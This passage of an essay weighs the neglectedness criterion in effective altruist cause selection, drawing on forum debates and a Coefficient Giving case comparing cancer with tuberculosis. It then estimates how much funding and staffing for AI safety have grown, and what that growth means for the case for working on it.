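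He gives two examples from crowded fields. The world spends over $2 trillion a year on scientific research, yet Open Philanthropy's science programme supported work on computational protein design that went on to win a Nobel Prize. US politics is also well funded, yet effective altruists have started or funded polling and message-testing work that outcompeted established organisations.

Dickens replied that he couldn't think of a good intervention that wasn't neglected. He thought "scientific research" was far too broad a category, and compared Levin's argument to saying that shrimp welfare isn't neglected because animal shelters receive a lot of money. Levin accepted this, but said that people make the same mistake when they dismiss US politics. He also thinks campaigns spend badly, possibly because people who work in politics find it hard to separate strategy from their other beliefs. If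 he is right, message-testing is a stronger example than protein design, which may have been a neglected part of a crowded field. Badly run campaigns would mean that good opportunities can remain even in the parts of a field that already get the money.

Karthik Tadepalli defended neglectedness as a way to avoid paying for what others would fund. If think tanks already planned to run a poll and funders were eager to pay for it, another donor's grant would make little difference, however important and tractable the poll was. Benjamin Tereick similarly argued that knowing how many people are trying to solve a problem helps you guess whether someone else will solve it if you don't. Levin at first asked what this added, then agreed that it seemed relevant. But current spending can be a poor guide to what others will do next, as it was with the COVID-19 vaccine.

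David Moss thought the answer depends on whether you are judging a broad problem or a specific purchase. Malaria may be a large problem on which progress is easy, but it might already have all the money it needs, so it helps to check how neglected it is. When you judge a specific purchase of malaria nets, you can estimate its effect after allowing for the nets others will provide, and a separate neglectedness score adds nothing. Levin suspects the opposite, because people looking at a broad area tend to mistake a large budget for a lack of good opportunities.

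Levin himself allows that neglectedness may be useful for scanning thousands of possible causes, and the case for it is strongest there. Nobody can investigate that many causes in depth, so a quick test is worth having even if it sometimes rejects a good one. A commenter on saulius's post about causes that are too neglected likewise thought the informal framework was best suited to ruling causes out. Problems arise when people treat a cause that failed the quick test as if somebody had investigated it and rejected it.

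*Against neglectedness* uses climate change as its main example. The 80,000 Hours profile at the time listed US government spending of about $8 billion a year among the arguments against working on climate change, and the critique's author had often heard people dismiss the problem as "not very neglected". A budget of that size is weak evidence by itself against working on it, because a problem so large and varied can absorb far more money than a small one before the good opportunities run out.

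People can also be tempted to make the opposite mistake. David Althaus, replying to Levin, said that neglected topics tend to be intellectually interesting and especially appealing to contrarians. He thought he had probably spent too much time on subjects such as universes created in a laboratory.

### Movements and careers

A 2025 forum post argues that neglectedness steers effective altruists away from large social movements. Its main example is the abolition of slavery, which the British Empire enacted in 1833 and the United States in the 1860s. The post credits abolition to mass mobilisation and broad coalitions. In such a movement, more supporters can make the cause more visible and harder for politicians to ignore, which brings in still more supporters. The post suggests, as a rough rule, that neglectedness is an advantage for donations and a disadvantage for political action.

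Returns can increase in politics, since a campaign for a law may achieve little until it wins over a majority. But abolition is a movement that succeeded, and its success doesn't tell us how much one more supporter helped. Somebody who joins a protest of 100,000 people adds one person to it, and could have spent the day on something else. One commenter on the post therefore asked for specific reasons to think that effective altruists' support would speed up a particular movement. That seems a fair request, and a movement's large membership doesn't show whether their support would speed it up.

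Several forum users also think neglectedness suits donations better than careers, because people differ in their skills in a way that dollars don't. For this reason, *Against neglectedness* proposes comparing pairs of causes and people. 80,000 Hours replies that its framework already includes personal fit, which can change a comparison by a factor of 100. Its career guide also says that a good enough fit can justify choosing a less pressing problem.

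Money and people can also make each other more useful. A reply to *Against neglectedness* suggests measuring a field's effective resources as

funding^0.5 × talent^0.5

On this formula, if funding quadruples and the number of workers stays the same, each extra worker adds twice as much to effective resources. But effective resources have also doubled, so under logarithmic returns an additional unit is half as valuable. The two effects cancel, so the value of another worker depends only on how many workers there already are. If returns diminish more slowly, extra funding makes another worker more valuable. In both cases, a large budget may be a poor reason for a job-seeker to reject a field. This also counts against 80,000 Hours' practice of using the lower of the money and staff scores, at least for people choosing a career.

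### How Coefficient Giving now weighs the factors

Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* (2025) reports that over the past decade the funder has come to put significantly more weight on importance, and that it now puts somewhat less on tractability than in its early years. All else equal, it still prefers neglected causes, where it has found that early money can do an unusual amount of good. But it doesn't require a cause to be neglected, because funders with expertise can often find good opportunities in crowded areas.

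One of its examples compares cancer with tuberculosis. Cancer kills roughly eight times as many people but receives roughly 100 times as much research funding (over $80 billion a year, against $800 million). Tuberculosis is 100 times as neglected by budget alone, but about 12 times as neglected relative to deaths.

The quantified formula multiplies the three factors, so giving one of them more weight makes no sense. Coefficient Giving uses the factors more loosely, as indicators of cost-effectiveness, so it can reasonably rely less on one that is hard to measure. It has found tractability hard to assess over the medium term because a cause that looks intractable in year two may look tractable by year five. It cites its early support for the movement to allow more housing in American cities. That movement later won major reforms in New York and California.

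That experience is awkward for Levin's proposal, which relies heavily on judging tractability. A donor who looked only for obvious progress at the current margin might have passed over housing reform in its early years. The donor could much more easily have seen how little money the movement received, although that alone couldn't have shown that it would succeed.

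## How neglected is AI safety now, and does the case for working on it still hold?

AI safety is research and policy work meant to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. Effective altruists began arguing for it when hardly anyone did it, and their argument made four claims:

- The stakes are very large, because advanced AI could kill everyone or permanently take humanity's future out of its own hands.
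- Few people work on the problem.
- More work would help.
- The neglect has a bad cause. Most of the people who stand to lose don't exist yet, so they have no votes and no buying power.

80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* still makes all four. It calculates that cutting the risk of human extinction by one percentage point is worth about 80 million lives, even without counting future generations. Experts disagree about how large the risk is. In a survey of AI researchers that 80,000 Hours cites, the median estimate of the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome was over 5%. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, puts the chance of extinction from AI within 30 years at 10–20%.

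It is harder to tell whether more work would help. 80,000 Hours hopes that many small improvements will add up, and that researchers can use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that the only answer is to stop building generally capable AI. Others, often at AI companies, expect to solve the problem as a normal part of building their products. If either of the last two views is right, an extra safety researcher achieves little, even if there are few others.

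AI safety was neglected partly because future people can't vote or buy things, and partly because some experts in 2015 thought the problem was remote. That year the AI researcher Andrew Ng compared fear of an AI takeover to "worrying about overpopulation on Mars". In 2023 hundreds of AI scientists signed a statement that put extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, which suggests that the early neglect was partly a mistake. But the argument about future people gets weaker as forecasts put a catastrophe sooner, because one within ten years would also kill people who can vote and buy things now, and they have every reason to want it prevented.

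### The early evidence

In 2012 GiveWell examined 82 foundations and found two working on nuclear proliferation and one on biological threats. It found none working on other global catastrophic risks, except climate change. GiveWell thought such risks suited philanthropy because no natural interest group lobbies governments to prepare for them. It also worried that nobody could easily tell whether a project had succeeded.

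Total spending on AI safety in 2017 was about $9 million, according to one estimate. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated that between $10 million and $50 million went to reducing AI risk in 2020. On the 80,000 Hours scoring table, $10 million scores 8 for neglectedness and $50 million scores 6.6.

By 2016, 80,000 Hours had scored ten problems, with AI risk first and health in developing countries last. It rated AI risk over a thousand times more promising. Neglectedness alone could explain a gap that large, since 80,000 Hours now counts roughly $300 billion a year for global health, 30,000 times the $10 million for AI risk.

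### How much the field has grown

Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety, committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, according to *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people who seek or make grants, covers eleven funders. Many of its figures are best guesses and some money appears in two rows, so the totals below are rough.

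| Measure | Earlier | Latest | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time staff at AI safety organisations, technical and non-technical | 400 (2022) | 1,100 (2025) | 2.75-fold |
| AI safety papers at three major machine-learning conferences | 9, or 0.3% of all papers (2019) | 999, or 8.3% (2026, with one conference still to come) | 111-fold |
| Coefficient Giving's commitments to technical safety, security and building the field | $168 million (2024) | over $1 billion (2026, expected) | about 6-fold |
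| Grants from the eleven funders | about $550 million (2025) | about $1.8 billion (2026, expected) | about 3-fold |

Ord's 2020 range for spending across the whole field now looks like a single organisation's budget. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) announces that one research nonprofit raised more than $30 million in commitments in 2025 to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30.

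The staff count leaves out researchers at universities and elsewhere who do similar work under another name, and it includes some people who work on AI safety only part of the time. Technical staff rose from 300 to 600, and non-technical staff, in areas such as policy and advocacy, from 100 to 500. Some of that fivefold rise may come from a more complete list.

An AI model classified the papers from their titles and abstracts. Specialist safety organisations and funders were involved in 5 of the 9 papers in 2019, but in only 150 of the 954 that the classifiers could check in 2026. Most of the growth therefore came from researchers with no known link to these groups. Some of this research would probably go ahead without effective altruists' money, so funding more research like it would make less difference.

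Governments now work on AI safety too. The staff count for 2025 includes about 75 people at the UK's AI Security Institute, 50 at the European AI Office and 10 at the equivalent US body. A separate tally of funding up to mid-2026 includes about $159 million from the UK institute, $74 million from ARIA (a British research agency), $36.5 million from Canada, and about $20 million each from Australia and the US National Science Foundation. These are totals over several years, so they can't be added to the annual figures above.

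AI companies publish little about how many people they employ on safety. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, suggests that these employees might all fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred people. The staff count includes only about 90 technical people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta.

### Pledges are not yet spending

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, sold shares to the public in November 2026. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that the company's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which was worth $112 billion at the offering price. That is about 60 times what the eleven funders expect to give to AI safety in 2026.

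Nobody knows how much of the money Anthropic's founders have pledged will go to AI safety. The company's filing describes the pledges as voluntary and revocable, and doesn't specify their timing or recipients (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). According to the US Treasury Secretary, at least one co-founder will donate to a savings programme for American children. Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, which could support nonprofits or pay groups of people directly, including to address AI's effects on workers. Many employees also want to give, and the company matches their gifts of shares. But many can't sell or donate most of their stock until spring 2027.

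If the founders gave a tenth of the $112 billion to AI safety, spread evenly over ten years, they would add about $1.1 billion a year, close to what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026. A hundredth would add about $110 million a year, less than Coefficient Giving committed in 2024.

The field has relied on one company's wealth before. The FTX Future Fund gave about $32 million to AI safety projects in 2022, then closed when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it went bankrupt that November. Some recipients had to return their grants.

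The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, has begun making grants. The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists no AI safety funding from it in 2025 and estimates $250 million for 2026. That estimate covers the foundation's whole "AI resilience" programme, which also works on biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people.

Coefficient Giving's commitments are firmer than a pledge, but grantees will spend some of the money in later years. Its recent grants include more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety lab, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Counting all of this as 2026 spending overstates how crowded the field is this year and understates how crowded it will be in 2027 and 2028.

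### What growth does to the score

Two points on the 80,000 Hours scale mean a factor of ten, so growth from 400 to 1,100 people costs 2 × log₁₀(2.75), or about 0.9 points. Under logarithmic returns, an extra person's impact falls to 400/1,100, or about 36% of its earlier level. The same method gives the effect of larger increases:

| Growth in resources | Points lost | Marginal impact compared with before | Share solved by a doubling that would offset it, if it was 1% before |
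|---|---|---|---|
| 400 to 1,100 people | 0.9 | 36% | 2.75% |
| Tenfold rise in funding | 2 | 10% | 10% |
| $50 million to $1.8 billion | 3.1 | 3% | 36% |

The last row compares the top of Ord's range with expected grants in 2026, and the two don't cover exactly the same work. The bulletin's $550 million for 2025 is a safer comparison, and it is still an 11-fold rise.

A higher estimate of the problem's scale could offset the loss instead, but a higher probability of catastrophe can increase that estimate only so much. 80,000 Hours once guessed that the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI within 100 years was around 10%. That guess would have to rise to about 28% to make up for the growth in staff, and to 100% to make up for a tenfold rise in funding. Anyone who started near 10% and thinks an extra dollar does as much good as it did in 2020 must therefore believe that the problem has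 become more solvable, that a catastrophe would be even worse than they had assumed, or that returns aren't logarithmic.

Solvability may have risen, since researchers can now test ideas on capable models, and 80,000 Hours says many concrete projects seem likely to help at least a bit. A tenfold improvement is much harder to support, especially when people in the field still disagree radically about what needs doing.

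Shorter forecasts for the arrival of advanced AI both weaken and strengthen the case for working on safety. If these forecasts are right, slow research has less time to pay off, which lowers solvability. But much of the work people once expected in the 2040s would also come too late, so the total effort before advanced AI arrives may be smaller than it seemed in 2016. An extra researcher today would then be a larger share of that total.

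Returns may also have fallen more slowly than logarithmic returns would imply. Julian Hazell of Coefficient Giving says that its technical safety grants rose from $40 million in 2024 to over $140 million in 2025 while their impact per dollar stayed about the same. If returns were logarithmic, growth of that size across the whole field would have cut the value of an extra dollar by more than two-thirds. He attributes the steady impact to the team having had too few people to find and assess good projects, so the first $40 million hadn't used up the best ones. This evidence is useful but limited, because Coefficient Giving is judging its own grants and nobody can yet measure how much they reduced the risk.

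Money has also grown faster than staff. The scoring table assumes about $100,000 a year for each worker, but $550 million divided among 1,100 people is $500,000 each. The 2025 scores are about 4.5 for money and 5.9 for staff. 80,000 Hours' rule is to use the lower score, so AI safety now rates as slightly less neglected than factory farming, which receives about $400 million a year.

For someone choosing a career, the number of people working on AI safety matters more than the amount of funding. Under the square-root formula for funding and talent, assuming logarithmic returns, an extra worker's impact has fallen to 36% of its 2022 level, while the impact of an extra dollar has fallen much further since 2020. Coefficient Giving also reports that there are more promising projects than people to work on them.

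### Small compared with what?

People who call AI safety neglected often compare it with AI development. 80,000 Hours compares about 1,000 researchers working on alignment and control with hundreds of billions of dollars a year of investment in more powerful AI. Alignment means getting AI systems to do what their designers intend, and control means limiting the harm they can do if that fails. In 2020 the comparison was between roughly $50 million for safety and billions for development. Both have grown enormously, so the ratio between them has changed far less than the safety budget.

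The ITN formula uses the absolute amount of work on AI safety, rather than its ratio to spending on AI development. If AI safety mainly means discovering general methods that work on any system, the next discovery is worth about the same whether companies spend $10 billion or $500 billion on development. But if every new model brings new failures, researchers have to keep pace with developers, and faster development makes the problem harder to solve. The ratio is then informative, but its effect should be counted under solvability. Raising the neglectedness score as well would count it twice.

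Company safety work is just as hard to classify. A firm that wants to sell a reliable assistant has its own reasons to stop it from lying or ignoring instructions, so some of this work is indirect effort. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, grew out of safety research and became a standard way to build commercial chatbots. By one count, papers on it rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025. Counting all of this work would make AI safety look crowded, but excluding it would leave out a method that companies now use on most chatbots. It seems reasonable to handle it the way indirect effort is usually handled, by leaving it out of the count and lowering the estimate of solvability for problems that companies would fix anyway.

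Companies have much less reason to work on other parts of the field. 80,000 Hours estimates that only tens of people focus directly on preventing a small group from using AI to seize power. In the conference data, 657 papers are about interpretability, the study of how models work internally, compared with 9 on control and 2 on the welfare of AI systems. A gap that large probably reflects a real difference in effort, although conference papers are a poor measure of policy work and research published elsewhere.

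Policy is harder to judge. Michael Dickens, in *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025), calls policy and advocacy on existential risk from AI "much more neglected than technical research". His claim is convincing for lobbying, but less so for policy research as a whole. The AI industry spent over $100 million lobbying the US federal government in 2025, while the largest AI safety group of the type that can lobby freely under US tax law spent $310,000. The staff count of 500 non-technical people against 600 technical seems to contradict Dickens, but the 500 include staff at think tanks and government offices with much broader aims, and few of them campaign. If lobbying is judged as a separate problem, its scale should also cover only what lobbying could change.

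### When AI does the research

Headcounts don't include the work that AI agents do. According to 80,000 Hours, the leading AI companies already use AI extensively in their research, particularly for coding. Safety researchers can use the same tools.

This doesn't necessarily make an extra person less useful. If agents triple what every safety researcher gets done, a newcomer adds three times as much work to a field that is already doing three times as much. Under logarithmic returns the two changes cancel, so the headcount can still be used to estimate how much an extra person helps.

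Staff numbers stop being a good measure of effort if AI agents work largely without people. If agents did as much by themselves as the 1,100 staff do, an extra person would add half as large a share of the total, which would lower the neglectedness score by another 0.6 points. Spending on computing power would then be a better measure than staff, but much of it happens inside companies that don't publish the figure. Agents will probably help most with problems where researchers can easily measure success. Nobody has a simple test for whether a government will use AI to entrench itself, so human effort may remain the better measure for such problems.

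### What advisers and funders now recommend

80,000 Hours still ranks loss of control of advanced AI and AI-enabled concentration of power among its top three problems, nearly tied with engineered pandemics. It says that far too few people work on AI risks and that a newcomer could still be among the first 10,000 to do so. But it accepts that these risks "have become less neglected" and asks whether some stranger problem is now where AI safety was in 2015. Its candidates include the moral status of digital minds and the gradual loss of human influence in an automated economy.

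It also suggests that working on AI risk is plausibly 100 times more impactful than working on global health, partly because AI risk receives under 1% as much investment. This is still true after the recent growth in funding, since the $1.8 billion spent on AI risk is 0.6% of the $300 billion spent on global health. Another tenfold rise would bring AI risk to 6% and reduce its advantage from neglectedness from about 170-fold to about 17-fold.

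Coefficient Giving bases its case more on urgency. It thinks that transformative AI may arrive within a few years, and that money given now is worth more than money given in two years because organisations need time to hire and plan. It also wants the field to be ready for new donors. Its appeal *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* says that perhaps most of the useful activities have no significant project behind them. Its examples include AI policy in overlooked countries and better specifications of how models should behave. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* reports that many critical gaps have attracted no good applications. A field can evidently receive $1 billion a year from one funder and still have gaps like these, because funders can't pay for projects that nobody has started.

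Others go further and argue that the established parts of the field are no longer neglected. William MacAskill's *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* argues that effective altruists should expand well beyond traditional AI safety into areas such as AI welfare, AI persuasion and the concentration of power. Some writers on the EA Forum tell individual donors to stop funding safety research and pay for lobbying instead, because large foundations have plenty of money for research but face legal limits on political spending.

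That advice fits the figures for a small donor. Another $10,000 for a well-known research group adds little to what large funders already offer it, and may only replace money they would have given. The case is stronger for someone who could start a needed project that doesn't exist yet, or assess grants well enough to help a funder spend its money, because the number of such people has grown much more slowly than the funding.
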